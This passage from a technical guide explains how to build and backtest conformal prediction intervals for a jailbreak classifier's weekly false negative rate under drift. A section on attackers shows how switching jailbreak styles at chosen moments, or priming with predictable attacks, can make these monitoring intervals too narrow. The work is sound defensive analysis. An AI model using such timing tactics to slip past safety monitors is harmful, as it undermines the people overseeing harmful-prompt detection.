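A bound in *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) helps to explain the collapse. It splits the coverage error into a sampling term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ and the mismatch that remains between the weighted calibration data and the new data. Equal weights minimize the sampling term but do not reduce the mismatch.

Their method directly chooses limited weights that make the calibration data resemble the new data, instead of training a classifier. A selective version sets aside new cases that are too unlike anything in the calibration data and makes a coverage claim only for the rest. On molecular data, the method reduced coverage error by more than half compared with existing approaches. The cases set aside may be the most important for a safety team, so people should label them first.

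*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) fits the ratio model to the classifier's class scores, sorted by size, instead of its embeddings. For a safety classifier with two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, the sorted scores reduce to a single number, so perfect separation is much less likely. But the weights can be wrong if the shift involves something the sorted scores do not reflect.

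When each batch counts as one calibration point, the developer has 100 points, far fewer than Leong's 300. A ratio model based on averaged embeddings would separate old batches from new ones even more easily. One hundred batches can probably support a model that uses family, language and perhaps one or two other features, but no more.

### Two recent alternatives

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighting to text. The method needs unlabelled prompts from the new domain. A general-purpose model turns each prompt into an embedding, and a classifier estimates the density ratios from the embeddings. The method then replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight, which prevents an extreme ratio from making the prediction set include every answer. In the example with multilingual batches, this replacement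 would put 3/103 of the weight at infinity for both families.

The coverage guarantee subtracts a term that depends on how much the score distribution differs between calibration prompts and new ones. This term is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but measuring it requires labels from the new domain.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with 16 open language models, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and median coverage was below the target for several models. The new method raised median coverage for every model, with the largest gains where coverage had been worst, and made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

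The method would not have warned Leong about the collapsed weights. With Lin and colleagues' default setting, it reduces to ordinary conformal prediction when the calibration weights are uniformly low, because the largest weight is then equally low. They write that the method becomes more cautious in this case, which cannot be right with that setting. A developer who uses the method still has to check the weights.

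*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the new data instead of density ratios. The method assumes that the new labelled items are exchangeable with future items, but makes no assumption about how the data changed. Some of the new labels are used to train an audit model, which predicts where the old classifier is likely to be wrong. The rest are used to calibrate the prediction sets, so overall coverage is guaranteed even if the audit model is poor.

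Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, tumour images from two hospitals and photographs with reduced contrast, using between 200 and 5,000 new labels. Every method they compared reached 90% coverage overall, including ordinary conformal prediction with the old classifier, because all of them calibrated on new labels. The audit model raised coverage on the items where the old classifier was unreliable, while keeping the prediction sets fairly small. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is very small labelled samples, because the audit model and the calibration step have to share them.

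Domain-shift-aware weighting is worth trying when the new prompts have not yet been labeled and resemble some of the old ones. But if role-play prompts have become harder to detect, the developer needs new labels. For batch error rates, the closest equivalent of the audit model is a spread estimate fitted to recent batches. The developer would also need at least nine other batches for calibration.

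## Discounting old batches and correcting the interval from its misses

Density-ratio weights correct only for a new mix of batches. Two other methods make no assumption about how the data has changed. One gives each calibration batch less weight as it ages, and the other widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. Their guarantees are weaker than the 90% coverage that exchangeability provides.

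To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the developer calibrates role-play batches on their own and has one from each of the past 100 weeks.

### Weights that fall with age

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration batch a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and the new batch a weight of 1, for a total of $W = 1 + \sum_i w_i$. As with density-ratio weights, the half-width is the weighted 90% quantile of the plain or scaled residuals, with the new batch's share of the weight, $1/W$, placed at infinity. For weekly batches, a natural choice is $w_i = \rho^{\text{age}}$, where age is the number of weeks before the new batch. If $\rho$ is 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 weeks. The developer has to choose $\rho$ before looking at the calibration residuals.

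If the batches are exchangeable, these weights leave the 90% guarantee intact. Otherwise, coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{W}\, d_{TV}\!\left(R, R^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the list of all 101 residuals, and $R^{(i)}$ is that list with the new batch and batch $i$ swapped. The total-variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If 9% of old batches but 20% of new ones have a miss rate above 15%, the distance between the old and new distributions is at least 0.11.

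In the proof, the new residual is swapped into one of the 101 places, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the weights. If swaps did not change the distribution, the new residual would be a weighted random draw from the list, and coverage would be at least 90%, as with density-ratio weights. Each swap can change the coverage probability by at most its total-variation distance, so coverage is at least 90% minus the weighted average of the distances.

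The bound on coverage loss depends only on changes in the residuals. If jailbreak wording changes completely but the residuals keep the same joint distribution, the bound is zero.

### What the bound allows

When batches are independent, Barber and colleagues show that each distance in the bound is at most twice the distance between the distributions of batch $i$ and the new batch. The factor is 2 because a swap changes two places in the list.

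Suppose the distribution moves by 0.2 percentage points of total variation each week. A batch that is $k$ weeks old then differs from the new one by at most $0.2k$ points. With equal weights, the largest possible loss of coverage is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.002 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100)}{101} = 0.20$$

or 20 percentage points. The same sum with weights of $0.95^k$ gives 7.4 points. For a weekly movement of $\epsilon$ and a record of any length, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$, which is 8 points here.

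| $\rho$ | Weight at infinity | Effective sample size | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1.0% | 100 | 20.0 points |
| 0.99 | 1.6% | 92 | 16.6 points |
| 0.97 | 3.1% | 60 | 11.0 points |
| 0.95 | 5.0% | 39 | 7.4 points |
| 0.90 | just over 10% | 19 | 3.6 points |

With $\rho = 0.9$, as in the last row, a 90% interval for an error rate would run from 0% to 100%. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, states that the interval is infinite exactly when the new batch's share of the total weight exceeds the miscoverage level, here 10%. The weights, including the new batch's, add up to slightly less than 10, so the new batch holds slightly more than a tenth of the total. More data would not help, because the new batch's share is always above $1-\rho$. A 90% interval needs $\rho$ above 0.9, and a 95% interval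 needs it above 0.95.

If role-play miss rates are normal with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, a movement of 0.2 points in total variation corresponds to the average miss rate rising by only about 0.02 points a week, or 1.9 points over the whole record. If the predictor was right at the start of the record, the equal-weight interval would cover about 87% of new batches, although the bound guarantees only 70%. If the average miss rate rose by 0.2 points a week, the total-variation distances would be about ten times as large and the bound would be useless. The developer can't measure these distances with 100 batches, so the bound is more helpful for choosing $\rho$ than for reporting coverage.

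The bound also usually overstates how long coverage takes to recover from a sudden change. If the distribution changed abruptly $k$ batches ago and has been stable since, the coverage loss is at most $\rho^k$, which takes 45 weeks to fall below 10 percentage points when $\rho = 0.95$. Suppose instead that we measure coverage directly after the average miss rate jumps from 10% to 18% while the predictor stays at 10%. Ten weeks later, the age-weighted interval covers about 82% of new batches, while the equal-weight interval still covers less than half. With 5% of the weight at infinity, only one of the ten newest residuals can lie above the age-weighted half-width, so that half-width is usually the second largest of them.

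However, an interval that depends on one or two recent batches is unstable. It is also likely to be wider than necessary when there is no drift, since its coverage can then be as high as 95%.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on two and a half years of Australian electricity records, with a target coverage of 90% and $\rho = 0.99$. They used full conformal prediction with a linear regression, once with weights only on the residuals and once with weights in the regression too.

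| Data | No weights: coverage, width | Weighted residuals | Weighted residuals and regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Two abrupt changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Weighting the residuals restored most of the coverage by making the intervals wider. Weighting the regression too made them narrower than the unweighted intervals, because the predictions improved. The developer should likewise give recent batches most of the weight in the family averages. In split conformal prediction this needs no extra correction, because the predictor is fitted on batches separate from those used for calibration.

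### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the residuals alone and change which quantile the interval uses. The method keeps a working miscoverage level $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target $\alpha$. After each labelled batch it applies

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered, and $\gamma$ is a step size.

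With a target miss rate of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so one miss cancels nine successes. With 100 calibration batches, the half-width starts at the 91st smallest residual. One miss lowers the level to 0.055 and moves the half-width to the 96th smallest residual. A second miss in a row lowers the level to 0.01 and moves the half-width to the largest residual. After a third, the interval is 0% to 100%.

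The long-run guarantee follows from two facts. First, the level can never go below $-\gamma$ or above $1+\gamma$. Below 0 the interval includes everything, so it can't miss and the level rises. Above 1 the interval is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than $\gamma$, so the level can't overshoot either limit by more than that. Second, adding up the updates over $T$ batches gives

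$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}$$

Let $\bar{e}_T$ be the share of the first $T$ intervals that missed. If the starting level is at most one half, putting in the most extreme values of $\alpha_{T+1}$ yields

$$|\bar{e}_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}\right)$$

This holds for any sequence of batches, including one that an attacker has chosen. In the example, the right-hand side is $19/T$, which is about 37 percentage points after 52 weeks and 1.9 points after 1,000 weeks (about 19 years).

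Nearly all of that slack allows for too few misses, which is harmless. The limit on excess misses comes from $\alpha_{T+1} \ge -\gamma$, which gives $(0.1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 3$. The number of misses can therefore never exceed a tenth of the weeks by more than three, so there can be at most eight in the first year. That limit seems useful, but the method may have to give many intervals of 0% to 100% to meet it.

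The step size $\gamma$ controls how quickly the interval reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in experiments with thousands of steps. With that value, a miss would move the developer's half-width only from the 91st smallest residual to the 92nd. A larger step size makes the interval react faster but also makes the level fluctuate more when nothing has changed. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a stable classifier, the coverage of successive intervals would vary around 90% with a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points.

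Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and show four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected by chance for a true rate of 90%. But this result depended on dividing each prediction error by the predicted volatility. Without the division, coverage swung much further from the target, because the level had to adjust to every change in volatility. Scaled residuals should help the developer in the same way, because the level then needs to correct only for errors in the spread estimate.

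Late labels weaken the guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of $\tau$ steps splits the method into $\tau$ interleaved sequences. If this week's result first affects the interval three weeks from now, the level in week 4 depends on week 1, and the level in week 5 depends on week 2. Each of the three sequences can have three excess misses, so the developer's limit rises from three to nine, or 17 percentage points over a year. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that if a single level controls every interval instead, the correction may overshoot, because the method makes several predictions before the effect of an update is known.

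El Halabi and Brandt argue that the delay should be judged against how long past errors stay informative. A three-week delay is tolerable if a new jailbreak style stays in use for a year, but if attackers change styles every month, the correction mostly arrives too late.

### What the average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. Suppose a new style raises the role-play miss rate to 40% for good, and the developer keeps the old predictor and the old 100 calibration batches. Even the largest old residual is too small for the interval to reach 40%. Adaptive conformal inference then misses in weeks 1, 2 and 3, gives intervals of 0% to 100% for nine weeks, misses again in week 13, and repeats this ten-week cycle. Over the year it has seven misses and 45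 intervals of 0% to 100%. Its coverage is 87%, which is close to the target, but every interval narrower than 0% to 100% missed.

The remedy is to add the new batches to the calibration set and refit the predictor. A developer who reports the average coverage should also report how many intervals spanned 0% to 100% and whether the misses came in runs.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) examines how strictly a method can control long-run coverage without making its intervals worse in stable periods. Even with perfect 90% intervals, the number of misses over $T$ independent batches varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{T}$. If the permitted deviation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, the method has to keep correcting for chance, which makes its intervals worse. A method can stay within a limit that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ and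 still match split conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor.

Their method gives the ordinary split conformal interval unless one more miss would break the limit, when it gives the whole range, or one more success would break the limit on the other side, when it gives an empty set. With a limit of $\sqrt{T}$, the developer could have about seven excess misses after a year, more than three times the standard deviation of 2.2. The method would therefore rarely override the ordinary interval while the classifier and attacks are stable, but it reacts slowly when they change. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine such a limit with informative intervals under drift.

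### Adding local widths

Adaptive conformal inference widens every interval after a miss, even if only one kind of batch has become harder to predict. Online localized conformal prediction, from Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, combines the online update with widths that depend on the features. Zecchin and Simeone, in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, had earlier combined localization with online correction in a different way. Lai and Raskutti's method repeats these steps:

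1. Weight the residuals in a window of recent cases by how similar their features are to those of the new case.
2. Take the weighted quantile at the current working level as the half-width.
3. Once the outcome is known, update the level as in adaptive conformal inference, but keep it between 0 and 1.

The last restriction keeps every interval finite, since a level of 0 gives the largest residual in the window. It also weakens the guarantee. If the level is 0.01 and the interval misses, the full update would lower the level to −0.035, but the method stops at 0, so 0.035 of the correction is lost. Long-run coverage reaches the target only if these losses become negligible on average. Lai and Raskutti recommend recording them, since a large total means that the finite intervals are too narrow.

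Users must also set how quickly the weights fall with distance. A second version, OLCP-Hedge, runs the method with several settings and favours those that give narrow intervals without too many misses.

Lai and Raskutti simulated series in which each value depends on the previous one, with a 90% target and a window of 200 cases. In one simulation, the noise grew with the previous value. In another, the relation between successive values abruptly changed sign halfway through.

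| Method | Varying noise: coverage, width | Abrupt change: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, recent window | 90.0%, 3.61 | 86.9%, 7.36 |
| Local widths, fixed level | 89.4%, 3.45 | 87.9%, 6.08 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 90.0%, 3.74 | 90.0%, 7.91 |
| Online localized | 90.1%, 3.57 | 90.1%, 6.35 |
| OLCP-Hedge | 90.0%, 3.56 | 90.0%, 6.35 |

When the noise varied, the new method's intervals were only 1% narrower than those of ordinary split conformal prediction, but their widths changed with the noise. The methods without localization had too little coverage where the noise was high. After the abrupt change, the new method's intervals were 20% narrower than those of adaptive conformal inference at the same coverage. On electricity, influenza and stock-market data, OLCP-Hedge's intervals were 9%, 17% and 5% narrower. The version of adaptive conformal inference used in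 all of these comparisons also keeps its level between 0 and 1, so neither method could give infinite intervals.

The abrupt change in this simulation suits local widths. Once the relation reverses, the old predictor's errors are largest when the previous value is far from zero, so a known feature shows where the intervals should be wide. A new role-play style, however, may raise the miss rate without changing the family, language or batch size. These features then don't show where the intervals should be wide, and the method reacts much like adaptive conformal inference. Lai and Raskutti list informative features and a suitable measure of distance as requirements.

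With 100 batches, the developer can get most of the benefit by applying the online update to scaled residuals, without local weights. Oancea's method combines scaled residuals with weights for age, density ratio, similarity and economic regime, and adds an online correction. On 48 economic series with a 90% target, its coverage never fell below 80.7%, while a competitor with narrower intervals fell below 80% on five series. The weights accounted for only a small part of this reliability, which supports starting without them.

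### When an attacker chooses the moment

An attacker can wait until the interval is narrow and then switch to a new jailbreak. None of these methods can prevent the first miss, because they all update the interval using labelled batches. An alarm based on unlabelled scores may come sooner.

Age weights give no protection at the moment of the switch, when the bound $\rho^k$ is 1. They can even help an attacker who prepares by sending familiar, predictable jailbreaks for 20 weeks before switching. With $\rho = 0.95$, those 20 weeks carry 61% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weights, so the interval would be too narrow for the attacks that follow.

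Adaptive conformal inference maintains its long-run average coverage against any attacker, but the attacker can choose when the misses happen. After 20 successes in a row, the working level has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, so the interval's target coverage is only 80%. A sudden large rise in the miss rate can then cause five misses in a row before the interval widens to 0% to 100%, compared with three if the level had stayed at 0.1. A smaller step size slows the rise during quiet weeks but also slows the recovery afterwards.

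Online localized conformal prediction has the same delay. Its intervals stay finite, so there is no unconditional limit on the number of misses. But once the level is at 0, the half-width is the largest residual in the window, and each new miss adds its residual to the window. To keep causing misses, the attacker has to push the classifier's error rate further from the prediction every time.

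## Testing the interval on later data and reporting it

To check a finished interval, the developer has to write it down before the labels arrive and then count how often the measured false negative rate falls inside it. To keep the counts simple, suppose the developer now tests one batch a week, equally likely to be role-play or encoded.

### Testing in the order of deployment

Many model evaluations split the data at random into calibration and test sets. A conformal interval is almost certain to pass this test, because the random split makes the test batches exchangeable with the calibration batches. Coverage therefore averages at least 90% however much the error rate has drifted.

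Suppose a record contains 100 role-play batches, and in the last 20 a new style of prompt has raised the average miss rate from 10% to 18%. The predictor still predicts 10%. A random split puts new-style batches in both the calibration and test sets, giving a half-width of about 8.8 points and test coverage of about 90%. If attackers then use only the new style, the same interval covers about 58% of future batches. Calibrating on the first 80 batches and testing on the last 20 would have shown coverage of only about 32%.

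Real data show the same pattern. In Lee's study of business orders, coverage on held-out orders from the calibration months was between 84% and 99.9% across the eight tasks, but it later fell as low as 12%. In the air-quality data of Lawal and colleagues, validation on the months before December also did not predict the winter's failures.

A test in the order of deployment goes as follows:

1. Fit the predictor and the spread estimate on the earliest batches, say weeks 1 to 100.
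2. Calibrate on the next 100 batches, from weeks 101 to 200.
3. Compute an interval for each of weeks 201 to 224 using only what was known before labelling, and compare it with the measured rate.
4. Move every window forward by 24 weeks and repeat.

Piet and colleagues rolled forward one week at a time. If the developer will recalibrate every week in practice, the test should include weekly recalibration, so that it evaluates the whole procedure rather than one fixed half-width.

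The rules against training on stored prompts and against defining families by their results also apply to the test weeks. If the developer tries several discount rates for old batches and picks the one with the best coverage in those weeks, the developer needs to test that rate again on batches not used to choose it.

### Holding out whole attack families

A time-ordered test measures ordinary drift, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of attack if none appeared in the test weeks. The developer can simulate a new kind by removing a whole attack family from both fitting and calibration, then computing intervals for batches from that family.

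Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this kind of test on classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. For the classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the dataset was absent from training.

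The gap may arise partly because datasets are easy to recognize. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the 17 datasets in the final test (counting two merged datasets as one) were entirely malicious or entirely benign. For those 11, the source alone determines the label. But removing the features that seemed to depend on the source barely changed the result, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

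In the running example, a developer who held out the encoded batches would predict a miss rate of 10% for them. With role-play values and 50 prompts per batch, the variance formula would give an interval of about 1% to 19%, which would cover about 44% of the encoded batches. If the developer held out the role-play batches instead, the interval would be about 13% to 27% and would cover only 19% of them.

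Choosing which families to hold out together takes judgement. Fomin warns that the test is too easy when the remaining datasets share a method with the held-out one. A developer with separate families for Base64 and for simple ciphers should probably hold out both at once. Even then, the test can't measure how the interval would perform against an attacker who adapts to the classifier, because the prompts are fixed.

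### How many batches a verdict takes

Suppose four of the 24 test batches fall outside their intervals, for observed coverage of 83%. If true coverage is 90% and the misses are independent, the probability of four or more misses is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{24}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{24-k} \approx 0.21$$

so this result is compatible with the target. It is also what we would expect from much worse intervals, since 80% coverage produces 4.8 misses on average. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true coverage runs from 63% to 95%.

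How many batches would separate 80% from 90%? Let the test have a 5% chance of rejecting intervals with 90% coverage and an 80% chance of rejecting intervals with 80% coverage. The normal approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} + 0.842\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}}{0.2 - 0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for 5% and 80%. That is about 16 months of weekly tests. Because misses come in whole numbers, the exact figure is a little higher. With 69 batches, the developer would reject at 12 misses and have a 75% chance of detecting 80% coverage. Reaching the full 80% takes 78 batches and a cutoff of 13.

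Detecting a larger drop in coverage takes far fewer batches. When the new role-play style cut overall coverage to about 61%, the probability of six or more misses in 24 batches would have been about 95%, compared with 3% at 90% coverage. Half a year of weekly tests is therefore enough to detect a drop that large, but not a modest shortfall.

These numbers are optimistic because batches that share templates are not independent and the calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. If the developer never recalibrates, the second problem raises the chance that a valid method misses at least 12 of 69 batches from 4% to about 8%, so failing the test does not by itself prove drift.

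Bank regulators have the same problem with value-at-risk, a limit that a bank's trading loss should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* uses 250 daily observations. Rejecting every model with five or more misses would exclude 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models with 97% coverage. A cutoff of eight would exclude only 0.4% of accurate models but accept 52.4% of those with 97% coverage. Since no single cutoff keeps both errors low, the Basel Committee uses three zones. Results in the green zone raise little concern, and results in the red zone are extremely unlikely from an accurate model. In the amber zone, supervisors ask for more information before acting.

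For 24 weekly batches and a target coverage of 90%, the same rule would put zero to four misses in the green zone, five to eight in amber and nine or more in red. Intervals with a true coverage of only 80% would still land in the green zone 46% of the time, so a green result after 24 weeks is weak evidence that the intervals reach 90%.

### Which batches miss, and when

Four batches above the interval would be a reason to investigate, even though four misses counted without regard to direction would not. If errors are as symmetric as the example assumes, a symmetric 90% interval should have about 5% of batches above it and 5% below, and the probability that four or more of 24 batches land above it is 3%. When the classifier's miss rate is low, the expected share above may be higher than 5%, so the developer should estimate that share from the calibration batches.

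The order of the misses matters as well as their number. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, distinguishes two requirements for value-at-risk: misses must occur at the stated rate, and past misses must not help to predict the next one. Campbell argues that four misses in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, although a rule that only counts misses would flag the eight and not the four.

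If four misses fell at random among 24 weeks, there would be a 44% chance that at least two were in consecutive weeks, so one adjacent pair is little evidence that misses cluster. The chance of three or more in a row is 4%, and of all four in a row 0.2%. A standard test compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a success. With four misses, the first of these rates is based on at most four weeks, so looking at the longest run is more practical.

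A constant-width interval is most likely to fail the check of coverage by attack family and batch size, which also needs the most data. Distinguishing the constant-width interval's 82% coverage of encoded batches from 90% would take about 104 encoded batches, or four years at one every two weeks. The sizes of the errors are more informative than the count of misses, because each batch contributes a number instead of a yes or no. The developer can compare the average scaled residual between families and between small and large batches, and investigate if one group's average is clearly higher.

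It also helps to check whether wider intervals go with larger errors. Lawal and colleagues found that one method's widths still tracked its errors fairly well under a severe shift, although the intervals were much too narrow. Rescaling might repair such intervals, but if widths and errors are unrelated, the developer has to replace the spread estimate.

### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone rewards intervals that are too wide, and average width alone rewards intervals that are too narrow. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines them. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and a measured rate $y$, it is

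$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. At 90% coverage, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so each point by which the rate falls outside the interval costs as much as 20 points of width. A role-play interval of 3.8% to 16.2% scores 12.4 if it covers the rate. If the rate is 18.2%, it scores 12.4 + 20 × 2 = 52.4.

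The score is proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by giving the 5% and 95% quantiles they believe. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend averaging the score over time, which keeps it proper, and showing its three parts separately. For a safety classifier, the most important part is the penalty for error rates above the interval.

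The table below compares three intervals for the running example. The plain binomial interval is the family's average rate plus or minus 1.645 times the standard deviation due to chance alone. All figures are long-run averages under the example's normal distributions. Widths and scores are in percentage points.

| Interval | Role-play coverage | Encoded coverage | Overall coverage | Average width | Interval score |
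|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 90% | 90% | 90% | 17.1 | 21.6 |
| Constant width | 98% | 82% | 90% | 17.8 | 23.6 |
| Plain binomial | 48% | 84% | 66% | 11.8 | 28.5 |

The binomial interval is the narrowest and has the worst score because it leaves out the variation between weeks. It does worst on the large role-play batches, where sampling chance accounts for only a small part of the spread. A fairer comparison would use an interval that also includes an estimate of the variation between weeks. In simulations, *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* found that simple intervals for overdispersed counts still had coverage below the target with fewer than 20 past groups, while calibrated ones came close to it with as few as five.

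Scaling improves on constant width by about 2 points, which is too little to detect in 24 batches. Even when both methods are scored on the same batches, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power would take about 200 batches. Until that many are available, the known difference in batch size is a better reason to choose scaling than a comparison of scores.

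A good score does not establish coverage, either. Under a mild shift in the study by Lawal and colleagues, the method with the best average rank on this score fell well short of its coverage target because its intervals were narrow. An infinite interval would make the average score infinite, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) computes the score only for finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. An error-rate interval of 0% to 100% has a finite score of 100, so the developer can include it in the average.

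### A reporting template

A reader who did not build the interval needs to know what it predicts, which data it is based on and when to stop using it. The entries below illustrate this for the running example, and all the test results are invented.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | False negative rate that the developer will measure on the next weekly batch, at the current threshold |
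| Batch definition | All harmful prompts from one attack family in one week: about 400 for role-play, about 50 for encoded |
| Interval | 3.8% to 16.2% for role-play, 9.1% to 30.9% for encoded; scaled residuals, 90% target |
| Dates | Fitting in weeks 1–100, calibration in weeks 101–200, testing in weeks 201–224 (a real report would give calendar dates) |
| Calibration batches | 100, of which 50 role-play and 50 encoded |
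| Assumption | The next batch is exchangeable with the calibration batches |
| Coverage on later data | 20 of 24 batches (83%; 95% confidence interval 63% to 95%); 10 of 12 in each family |
| Misses | Three above the interval, one below; longest run two weeks |
| Width and score | Average width 17.1 points; average interval score 23.8; no intervals of 0% to 100% |
| Held-out families | 44% coverage for encoded and 19% for role-play, so not valid for new families |
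| Events that void the interval | A new classifier version or threshold; a change of labelling policy or judge; a batch from a new family; labelled results confirming a shift in error rates |

The developer should fix the list of voiding events before testing starts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call each bad week an exception and leave it out of the count. The report should still include any batch that arrives after a voiding event, but without a 90% prediction.
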